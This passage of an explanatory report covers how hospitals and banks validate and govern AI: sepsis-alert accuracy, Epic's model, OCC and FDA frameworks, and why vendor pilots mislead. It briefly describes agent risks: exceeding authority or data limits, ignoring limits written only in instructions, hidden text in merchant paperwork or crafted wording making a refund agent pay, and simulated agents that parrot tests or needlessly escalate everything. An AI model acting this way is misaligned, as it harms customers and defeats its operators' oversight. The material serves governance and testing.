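The share of alerts that are right is called the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the model's sensitivity (the share of sepsis patients who trigger an alert), its specificity (the share of other patients who don't) and the prevalence of sepsis:

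PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Of the four health systems, MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, at 0.92, and Oregon Health & Science University had 0.85. The table applies their published rates to 10,000 visits at each.

| Per 10,000 visits | MetroHealth | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Patients with sepsis | 180 | 640 |
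| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity | 96% | 88% |
| Correct alerts | 108 | 384 |
| False alerts | 393 | 1,123 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 22% | 25% |

The researchers reported 20% and 26% for the last row, which differ slightly from the table because of rounding. Only 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis trigger an alert, but there are 9,820 such patients, so false alerts outnumber correct ones by almost four to one. Oregon's model is worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, but its alerts are correct slightly more often because sepsis is more than three times as common there. If MetroHealth's model kept its sensitivity and specificity among Oregon's patients, about half of its alerts would be correct.

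MetroHealth could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the alert would then miss more cases, and it already misses 72 of the 180. Whether one correct alert in five is good enough depends on how the hospital responds to each alert. It may be fine if a nurse spends three minutes at the bedside. If an agent ordered antibiotics after every alert, it would treat about four patients needlessly for each one who needed the drugs.

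### The silent run and what follows it

A test on past records can make a model look better than it is. For example, a blood result may be stamped with the time the nurse drew the blood, even though it reached the record system an hour later, so the test gives the model information it would not yet have had in real use. In a silent run, the hospital connects the tool to live data but hides the scores from staff, then compares the scores with what happened to the patients. The hospital also learns how many alerts each ward would have received per shift, and can adjust the threshold before nurses start ignoring the alerts.

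The hospital should do this before the alert goes live, because an alert can change the outcome it predicts. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both in a doubtful case, that case may count as a correct prediction partly because of the alert.

The researchers accept that this could have inflated their results. They were somewhat reassured that the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new model went live. Ideally they would have run the old and new models silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts, so they ran only the old model silently, after the new one had replaced it.

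Silent runs, like tests on stored data, can't show how people respond to an agent's actions. Staff could compare the referral agent's urgent flags with the triage nurse's, but no patient would reply to its appointment offers because they wouldn't be sent.

The hospital then introduces the tool on a small scale, perhaps on two wards. WakeMed begins with small pilots among engaged clinicians, who are likely to report problems but may also use the tool more carefully than their colleagues would. Before a tool goes live, North Country checks that staff have finished their training, that the data are secure and that someone has defined how to measure performance. Afterwards, the manager responsible for the tool reports its results to the committee. The hospital evaluates the tool again every year and reviews it after major upgrades.

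These hospitals' accounts include much less about withdrawing a tool. The committee should decide in advance which results would lead it to switch off the sepsis alert, who may do so overnight, and what nurses should use instead. Finding a substitute may be the hardest part, since the four health systems relied on their alerts too heavily to silence them for a study.

### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of Epic's model became a standard example of why hospitals should test tools on their own patients' data. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents, according to Fierce Healthcare.

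Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the sepsis model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis in 2,552 stays (7%) by combining surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

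Michigan Medicine used an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended. At that setting, the model generated alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those stays, about one in eight, involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of all sepsis cases.

Healthcare Innovation reports that doctors still gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients whom the model missed. The alert could have been most useful for 183 patients with sepsis whom it flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. If staff had reassessed patients every time the score exceeded 6, they would have had to evaluate 109 to find one who developed sepsis within four hours.

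Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before go-live. It also said that staff might have missed the 183 patients without the model. The threshold does affect the number of false alarms, but it can't explain the low AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds. A higher threshold would also have missed more than two-thirds of the cases.

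The definition of sepsis probably explains more of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he considered its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone, imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model's use of antibiotics as an input also contributed. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by repeating the doctor's own suspicion.

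Michigan's result was fairly typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies of the model and finds an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites figures from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's figures were at the top of that range. Independent results were much closer to Epic's for the company's model of unplanned readmissions, at 0.70 compared with 0.73.

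Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, learns from a clinical definition of sepsis and trains on each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version at the four health systems, where its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. Between 13% and 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's.

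That is a real improvement, with some limits. All four systems had tuned the model on their own patients, so the results don't show how it performs without tuning. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour if a blood count isn't ready, which happened in 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The researchers did not test whether the alert saves lives.

The 2021 figures therefore describe the original version, which Epic has since replaced. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version and that more than 100 organisations still used the original. Some of those still using the original may have tested it and found that it works well enough for their patients, but others probably never checked.

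### How often hospitals do these checks

In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals that used predictive models tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias. These often-quoted figures cover only the 1,696 hospitals that used such models, or 65% of respondents, according to MedTech Dive. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly applies these percentages to all 2,425 hospitals that answered the question.

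The rates were somewhat higher a year later. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed answers from 1,752 hospitals that used predictive models in 2024. Of these hospitals, 66% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy on their own data, 53% had tested most or all for bias, and 53% monitored most or all after deployment. A third did none of these for most of their models, and 28% of that third were already using generative AI, which is harder to check.

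*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used the same surveys and found that the share of hospitals testing for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share testing for bias rose from 45% to 57%. Its 2024 figures are a little higher than Everson and colleagues', probably because the two teams selected hospitals and handled missing answers differently. Hospitals reported on their own testing, and "tested for accuracy" could mean anything from a full study to a look at a few dozen charts.

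Hospitals with less money do fewer of these checks. Bielick and colleagues report lower rates of evaluation at rural hospitals, at critical access hospitals (small, remote ones that get special federal support) and in deprived areas. Local validation takes money, expertise and enough patients. If a small hospital has 1,500 admissions a year and 2% of them involve sepsis, it has 30 cases a year for testing a sepsis alert. If the alert catches 18 of them, its sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 78%, so the hospital can't tell whether the alert is mediocre or good.

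Bielick and colleagues suggest that similar hospitals could pool their data and that vendors should supply ready-made tools for local testing. They also question whether hospitals should use AI that they can't afford to evaluate. Ruling out such tools may be too strict for billing, but it seems reasonable for a sepsis alert, at least until another hospital with similar patients has tested the alert.

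### Guidance, playbooks and certification

Until recently, US hospitals had no guidance on AI from the body that accredits most of them. On 17 September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies, released their first joint guidance. CHAI (2025) presented it as high-level advice that each organisation could adapt. It has seven parts:

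- policies and governance structures
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- ongoing monitoring of quality
- voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- training for staff

For the sepsis alert, this means the hospital should get validation and bias data from the vendor, test the alert on local data, and keep monitoring it once it is in use. The nearer a tool is to patient care, the more closely the hospital should monitor it.

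Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, point out that the Joint Commission had not made any of this guidance a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. They expect the guidance to matter mainly in court, where judges may use it to decide whether a hospital took reasonable care. They also doubt that many small hospitals can comply, and nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds.

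More broadly, they object that thousands of hospitals will repeat the same work. State agencies license doctors, so each hospital doesn't have to assess their competence from scratch, but no agency does the equivalent for AI, and medical-device law covers only some AI tools. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to test algorithms for hospitals. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics worry that a coalition with so many industry members could favour the dominant vendors. Shared testing would save a lot of effort, but it probably couldn't replace local checks entirely, because the same Epic model gave very different results at different hospitals.

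In 2026 CHAI published a set of governance playbooks, and a week later the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. More than 100 healthcare organisations helped develop the playbooks, which cover eight subjects, from AI policy to vendor management. The certification covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training.

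The certification covers the hospital's processes, not any AI product. A patient at a certified hospital can expect it to have a procedure for catching a bad sepsis alert, but can't conclude that the alert it uses works well.

England's National Health Service has two mandatory clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that uses it. Under the 2018 versions, each side must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log of the ways the software could harm patients, and write a safety case for each product explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The standards were not written with AI agents in mind, but the hazard log would suit the referral agent well, because someone at the hospital would have to write down "missed urgent referral" and explain what prevents it.

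## Which rules cover AI agents in banks and hospitals?

US banks and hospitals face few binding rules written specifically for AI agents. Older laws, such as the law on card disputes, still apply to what an agent does. Since November 2026, some bank examiners have also had a framework for asking about agents. In hospitals, the medical-device regulator examines an agent before use only if it counts as a device, and many don't.

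### What the April 2026 guidance leaves out

The US banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2, their guidance on model risk, because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", in the OCC's words. Under the guidance, banks should still use their existing risk management and governance to guide their controls on these tools, according to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

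SR 26-2 can cover one part of a product but not another. Suppose the refund agent checks a fraud score before it pays a customer. The score comes from a predictive model, so the bank can follow SR 26-2 when it validates that model. But the guidance doesn't cover what the agent does with the score, including paying the refund.

Banks can read the exclusion in two ways. On the looser reading, they may validate agents less thoroughly than credit scores because no guidance covers agents. Few people defend that position outright, though the Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* probably comes closest. The association, which represents retail banks, calls the core principles of model risk management a good starting point but says banks may find it harder to test every scenario before launch. It asks whether banks and supervisors could compensate with continuous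 monitoring, ongoing audits and circuit breakers.

The association is right that nobody can test every scenario, though its members would gain from launching sooner. The proposal's weakness is that monitoring usually finds an error after the agent has made it. A bank may accept that delay for a $500 refund it can reverse, but it should be much more reluctant if the agent can close accounts or send money abroad.

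On the stricter reading, banks should keep validating agents and adapt their methods. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks must still face the risks even though regulators consider definitive guidance impractical for now. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need to check that these systems operate safely. The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) argues that banks with a durable governance framework will be able to deploy AI faster than banks that treat model risk as a compliance exercise. It has a commercial interest in this claim because it advises banks on such frameworks.

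The stricter reading fits the text better, because the agencies kept their power to act against unsafe practices and told banks to rely on their existing risk management, which for most large banks includes validation. But many banks were already following the looser reading. The ProSight survey, which came before the April change, found that 42% of institutions never validate the systems in their separate AI inventories, so the exclusion can't have caused this lack of validation.

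American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left large gaps in coverage. The percentage is so high mainly because there were few such lawsuits in 2021, but the insurance gaps matter to a bank whose agent can make the same mistake thousands of times.

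In April the agencies also promised to issue a joint request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request invites comments and imposes no rules. The agencies were still only planning the joint request in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and there is no sign that they had published it by the end of November 2026. The FDIC has issued a separate request about its examinations of banks' technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC mentions agentic AI in that request and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments.

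### What supervisors were asking banks

Bank examiners began asking about AI well before they had a framework for it. In June 2026, sources told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. According to CNA, which carried the story, supervisors also asked about "kill switches" and whether AI tools could access or infer data beyond their authorised limits.

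By October the questions focused more on agents. According to the Reuters report in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking banks:

- what limits they place on these systems, and what stops an agent from exceeding its authority
- how they monitor and approve an agent's actions
- whether they can track and audit its decisions
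- whether people remain involved in key decisions
- how they can shut an autonomous system down

Regulators also asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology or used agents in cyber defence. They put the questions to banks of all sizes, in writing and in conversation. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and the regulators declined to comment, so the questions' exact wording isn't public. The sources said the regulators were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

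The bank with the refund agent could answer the first question by showing its specification, if software enforces the $500 limit. The agent might ignore a limit that appears only in its written instructions. The third question is harder to answer because the bank would need a log of every step, and a third of the banks in Risk.net's survey kept no logs for generative AI.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

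On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework that examiners can use to evaluate banks' AI. In the bulletin, "Super Intelligence" means the same technologies as "artificial intelligence", not machines that outthink people. An executive order published that October replaced the older term with the new one. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls the framework the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator.

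The framework creates no new requirements, and Steptoe reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because an agent's mistakes fall into categories that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance or credit risk.

Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow, with less weight given to how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Narayanan and Nagaraj make a similar point about access to live systems, but the OCC is making it as a supervisor.

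The framework has 16 components grouped under six "pillars". Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The questions in the last column are invented examples of what each pillar could mean for the refund agent.

| Pillar | Components | Possible question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it refund a bank fee, or only a card payment? |
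| Risk | Risk classification | What would a thousand wrong refunds in one night cost? |
| Control | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Could hidden text in a merchant's paperwork make it pay? |
| Oversight | Governance, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting | Who would notice if refusals doubled in a week? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | If staff stop it halfway through a case, who finishes the case? |
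| Assurance | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit | Can an auditor reconstruct why it paid a particular refund? |

The OCC also offers four illustrative risk tiers. Steptoe lists the seven factors behind them: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, and provenance, which includes whether the model comes from a vendor. Tier 4, the lowest, covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 1 covers uses with significant autonomy and a possible impact on customers or finances.

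Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) cites OCC examples that put real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting and agent-initiated customer messages in Tier 2. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, writing in the National Law Review, says payment agents and systems that release fraud holds may also get closer attention. The firm adds that the OCC doesn't prescribe a scoring formula or a fixed set of controls for each tier.

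The refund agent probably belongs in Tier 1. It pays customers without anyone's approval, it reads their account data, and nobody can fully explain its choices. The bank could argue for Tier 2 because each refund is small and often reversible. That argument would be much stronger if the bank also capped the agent's total daily payments.

### Boundaries that someone can test

According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests that a bank may state an agent's limits "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". The bank may also record which data and systems the agent can use, which actions it can take on its own, and when it must stop or ask a person.

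"Handles card disputes fairly and efficiently" is too general for any test to show that an agent violated it. "Never refunds the same payment twice" is testable, because a tester can simulate a timeout after the payment system sends the money and check whether the agent pays again. Line 5 of the refund agent's specification falls between the two. It requires the agent to hand over every case with "signs of a stolen identity", but two fraud specialists could disagree about what counts as a sign. To count the agent's mistakes, the bank would first need to list the signs, perhaps starting with a new delivery address and a changed phone number in the same week.

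The OCC also says a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. A reviewer who applied this idea to the specification would count the $180 refund as a failure because the agent never opened the shop's reply, even if a manager would have approved the payment.

Steptoe reports that the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary between runs or its behaviour changes with model updates, prompts or a vendor's modifications. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* adds that the OCC encourages tests for invented answers, hostile inputs and different responses to similar prompts.

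Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says the OCC allows banks to adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their model risk work to each use. That wording could support either reading of the April exclusion. A cautious bank might test an agent every week, while a bank in a hurry might consider a smaller check by less independent staff a sensible adaptation. The OCC's main principle points towards more testing for the refund agent, but the framework sets no minimum.

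Law firms advise banks to take the framework seriously because it shows what examiners may ask. The firms earn money from this advice, but the October questions suggest they are right, since the questions and the framework both cover limits, approvals, audit trails and shutdown. The framework applies only to institutions that the OCC supervises, mainly national banks and federal savings associations. State examiners have their own AI framework, which the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published in September 2026.

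### The older laws that bind the refund agent

The firmest rules for the refund agent come from consumer law. If the customer paid by credit card, the federal Truth in Lending Act and its regulations treat undelivered goods as a billing error. The bank generally has to resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and in no more than 90 days. It can reject a claim of non-delivery only if it conducts a reasonable investigation and finds that the seller delivered or sent the goods as agreed.

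These rules make no exception for software. If the agent refused a claim without opening the merchant's reply, the bank would struggle to show that it had investigated reasonably. A needless refund would usually cost only the bank money. The bank therefore has a stronger legal reason to test for wrongful refusals than for wrongful payments, even though wrongful payments are easier to see in its accounts.

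The agent's messages can break the law too. According to Legal 500, the OCC warns about AI that invents fees, interest rates, account status or policies. It suggests that banks limit what a system can tell customers automatically and, after an error, identify everyone affected and assess the harm to each person. The refund agent's specification includes neither measure. It bars the agent from disclosing account data to strangers, but not from telling the account holder about a refund deadline that doesn't exist.

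### When hospital software is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US and must authorise many of them before companies can sell them. Software can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including software for scheduling appointments, billing and other administrative support.

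The Act also exempts some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a clinician decide about a patient. It has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

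The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It now says it will generally not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Previously, the FDA expected the software to offer more than one option. It remains stricter about time-critical decisions, because a clinician with only minutes to act can't check the reasoning, so the sepsis alert would probably count as a device.

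Agents don't fit these conditions well because Congress wrote them for software that advises a professional, who then acts. The table shows where different hospital agents would probably fall.

| What the agent does | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Books visits, sends reminders or prepares bills | Not a device, because this is administrative support |
| Drafts a visit note from a recording | Usually not a device, unless it also suggests a diagnosis or treatment |
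| Recommends a treatment to a doctor and shows its reasons | Exempt if it meets all four conditions |
| Tells a patient what her symptoms may mean | Not covered by the decision-support exemption, which applies only to advice for professionals |
| Chooses a drug and orders it without a doctor's approval | Not covered by the exemption, because no professional reviews a recommendation; probably a device |

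The same action by an agent can be clerical or medical. An agent that enters a drug order is doing clerical work if a doctor chose the drug, but it is making a treatment decision if it chose the drug itself, even if the two orders look identical in the patient's record. Similarly, a message telling a patient that their appointment is at 9 a.m. is administrative, but one telling them that their chest pain can wait until Thursday is medical advice.

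The FDA doesn't examine most agents that schedule, bill, send reminders or draft notes before hospitals use them, and other federal regulators generally don't either. Privacy law still limits how these agents handle patient data, and a court can decide after an injury whether the hospital was careful. Since the Joint Commission's certification doesn't assess individual tools, the hospital's committee may be the only body that reviews such an agent before it reaches patients.

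### Where the referral agent falls

The law excludes the referral agent's routine bookings, because they are administrative support. Its decisions about urgency are harder to place.

When the agent flags a referral as urgent, it alerts the triage nurse, who can read the letter and disagree. That could meet the third and fourth conditions if the nurse has enough time and can see which criterion the agent applied. But if the agent misses a worrying laboratory result on page nine and books a routine appointment eleven weeks away, no professional receives a recommendation to review. The exemption seems unlikely to cover that decision.

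A vendor could reply that the agent doesn't diagnose anything and only applies the hospital's criteria, as a clerk would. The FDA might accept this for a simple rule such as "flag every letter marked urgent". The argument would be less convincing for an agent that interprets symptoms and test results in free text. The FDA's view may depend heavily on what the vendor claims, because a product's intended use helps determine whether it is a device. A product sold as a "scheduling assistant" that also sorts patients by urgency could reach a hospital without any FDA review.

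If a product combines device and non-device functions, the FDA can consider how the non-device part affects the safety of the device part. A reviewer might ask whether a shortage of open appointments makes the agent less likely to mark a referral as urgent, and the hospital's committee should ask this even if the FDA doesn't.

The hospital could also have the triage nurse approve every urgency decision, including the routine ones. This would strengthen the case for the exemption and, more importantly, give the nurse a chance to catch the result on page nine. But she would again have to read every referral, which would remove much of the reason for buying the agent.

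### The European Union and Singapore

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on some of these uses. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless the AI is used to detect fraud. The high-risk class also includes AI that is a medical device or part of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess that device. IBM, comparing the Act with SR 26-2, lists the main duties: risk management across the system's life, controls on data quality, documentation, human oversight, standards for robustness and accuracy, and monitoring after release.

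These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them for credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amending law took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, so it has no separate category for agents. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because deciding a card dispute isn't assessing creditworthiness. It would become high-risk if the bank also let it lower a customer's credit limit after judging that she might not repay. Either way, the bank would have to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. The referral agent's classification depends mostly on whether EU law treats it as a medical device. The Act separately lists the triage of emergency patients as high-risk, but sorting outpatient referrals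 is a different task.

The EU's approach is clear for credit scores but fits the refund agent poorly, since the agent can move money without assessing anyone's credit. The OCC's framework suits the agent better, but it isn't binding on banks.

Singapore's financial regulator has addressed agents more directly. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The refund agent would rate high on reliance because nobody approves its decisions, even if the bank considered the impact of each refund small.

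In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which oversees digital industries, published a voluntary framework for agents in any sector. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, decide when a person must approve an action, and introduce the agent gradually. It also recommends testing the whole workflow as well as the final answer, and repeating the tests because an agent may behave differently each time. For the refund agent, that would mean running the same $180 dispute many times and checking in each run whether the agent opened the shop's reply.

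## Why do vendor pilots say little about full-scale use?

Before a bank or hospital buys an agent, the vendor often offers a pilot, a trial with limits on time, users, cases or permissions. A good result shows that the agent can do the job under those limits. It is much weaker evidence about what happens without them, because most of the limits also keep errors rare or limit the harm they do.

Suppose the refund agent's vendor runs a six-week pilot at the bank. The agent handles 500 disputes for a team of volunteers, who check its decisions and send the refunds themselves. Two of the vendor's engineers sit nearby. If the pilot goes well, the bank will give the agent every dispute it receives, about 2,000 a week.

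| | Pilot | Full use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Mostly simple disputes with complete records | Joint accounts, missing paperwork, customers who lie | The agent makes more errors |
| Staff | Volunteers who want it to work | Everyone, including people who never asked for it | Staff give it worse information and catch fewer errors |
| Permissions | Drafts refunds | Sends refunds | The same error now costs money |
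| Software | A clean copy of the records | The bank's old payment system | Late or missing data cause new errors |
| Volume | About 83 disputes a week | 2,000 a week | One fault can affect hundreds of customers |
| Attention | Someone reads every case | Someone reads a sample | More errors reach customers |
| Vendor support | Engineers in the room | A support queue | Each fault lasts longer |

An agent's permissions also determine which errors it can make. An agent that only drafts refunds can't pay a customer twice after a timeout, so this pilot can't test whether the agent follows line 4 of its specification, which forbids double refunds. The bank wouldn't find out how it handles a timeout until the agent was issuing real refunds.

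How closely people can check the agent's work depends mostly on the number of disputes. At five minutes per dispute, the volunteers need about seven hours a week to check everything. Checking 2,000 disputes a week would take 167 hours, the work of more than four full-time employees. Few banks would pay for that, since the agent is supposed to save labour.

The engineers affect the pilot's success rate too. If a merchant changes its delivery form and the agent misreads the new one, an engineer can correct the agent's instructions within hours, and the pilot has only two or three failures. In full use, the bank might wait a week for the vendor to respond. If 2% of disputes involve that merchant, the agent gets about 40 disputes wrong that week.

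Higher volume may also attract fraud. When an agent handles 83 disputes a week for a hand-picked group of customers, few people will look for wording that makes it pay. Once it handles every dispute at a large bank, people have more reason to look for such wording and share what works.

### The same agent with harder cases

The success rate would fall even if only the cases changed. Say the agent succeeds on 98% of routine disputes and 70% of hard ones. Hard disputes make up 10% of the pilot but 40% of the bank's full workload:

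Pilot: 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%

Full use: 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 70% = 86.8%

Failures rise from 4.8 per hundred disputes in the pilot to 13.2 in full use, although the agent is no worse at either kind of dispute. The pilot has 24 failures in six weeks, or four a week. Full use has 264 a week, 240 of them on hard disputes.

A pilot can include few hard cases even when no one is trying to skew the results. The vendor may ask for disputes with complete records so that the team can start quickly, and the bank may exclude vulnerable customers out of caution. Both choices are sensible for a first trial, but they make the pilot's headline figure a poor predictor of how the tool will perform in full-scale use.

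The bank could correct for this if the vendor reported the two success rates separately, rather than only the 95.2%. Each extra 10 percentage points of hard disputes adds 2.8 failures per hundred disputes, so the bank would only have to count the hard disputes in its own files. It also needs to define "hard" by something visible before the agent starts, such as a second account holder or a missing reply from the merchant. Otherwise people will be tempted to call a dispute hard because the agent failed on it.

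Even then, the forecast would be rough because the pilot contained only 50 hard disputes. The agent succeeded on 35 of them, or 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. That range would mean about 9 to 19 failures per hundred in full use, before allowing for the other changes in the table.

### What the agent gets credit for

A pilot can also mislead the bank about how much the agent helps. Suppose staff used to spend 40 minutes on a dispute, much of it hunting for paperwork. To prepare for the pilot, the bank scans its records and adds a fixed program that looks for earlier refunds of the same payment. During the pilot, with the agent also in use, staff spend 10 minutes on a dispute. The vendor says the agent saves 30 minutes, but the scanned records and the fixed program might have cut the time to 15 minutes on their own, in which case the agent saves only five.

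*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this baseline error when agents help a bank's validators check credit models. The method uses three arrangements: the validators' current practice, a fixed workflow with digital records and automatic tests but no language model, and the same workflow with an agent added for one task. The bank compares the first two to measure the gain from the workflow, and the last two to measure the agent's own contribution. The agent gets credit for detecting a fault only if the automatic tests missed it.

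To try out the scoring, Ahmadi Achachlouei built six versions of an artificial credit scorecard and planted five faults in them. The automatic tests caught three of the faults, including a wrong weight that changed an applicant's result from declined to approved. They missed the other two. In one, the developer's note described the predictions as acceptably accurate, but one group of customers had 45 defaults when the model had predicted 20.

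Five simple scripts then stood in for agents. One gave ideal answers. The other four had a flaw each:

- one repeated whatever the automatic tests had reported
- one escalated every case
- one reported harmless differences as faults
- one believed everything the developer wrote

Under ordinary scoring, all four flawed scripts looked modestly useful, finding three of the five faults and getting four of the six cases right. Under the stricter scoring, none found either fault that the tests had missed, while the ideal script found both. The stricter scoring also showed the downside of too much caution, because the script that escalated everything requested 12 unnecessary actions.

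Next, Ahmadi Achachlouei added a check to the automatic tests, and it caught the 45 defaults. The script that repeated the tests' results now found four of the five faults under ordinary scoring, although nobody had improved the script. If a vendor's agent also repeated the results of a bank's tests, the vendor could report progress whenever the bank improved those tests.

The experiment used no language-model agents, only scripts that behaved as designed. The results therefore show that the scoring can distinguish these behaviours, but they don't show how common the behaviours are among real agents.

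Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, says in *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) that an AI assistant called Compass AI has answered more than 500,000 questions from its business bankers, over three times faster than "traditional methods". The bankers previously had to search through documents and interpret them. Some of the speed-up may come from putting the documents in one searchable place, which could also have helped bankers using an ordinary search engine.

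### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

The same bank made a more serious misjudgement in 2025, when it used early results from a voice bot to decide how many staff it needed. The bot went live on the bank's customer enquiries line that June, according to the union quoted in iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. iTnews understood that the bot identified what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist where appropriate. MPA's *Brokers raise AI concerns as Commonwealth Bank wields the axe* describes the bot's job somewhat differently, as identifying and verifying customers and checking balances.

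In July the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. It claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, disagreed. Its article *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

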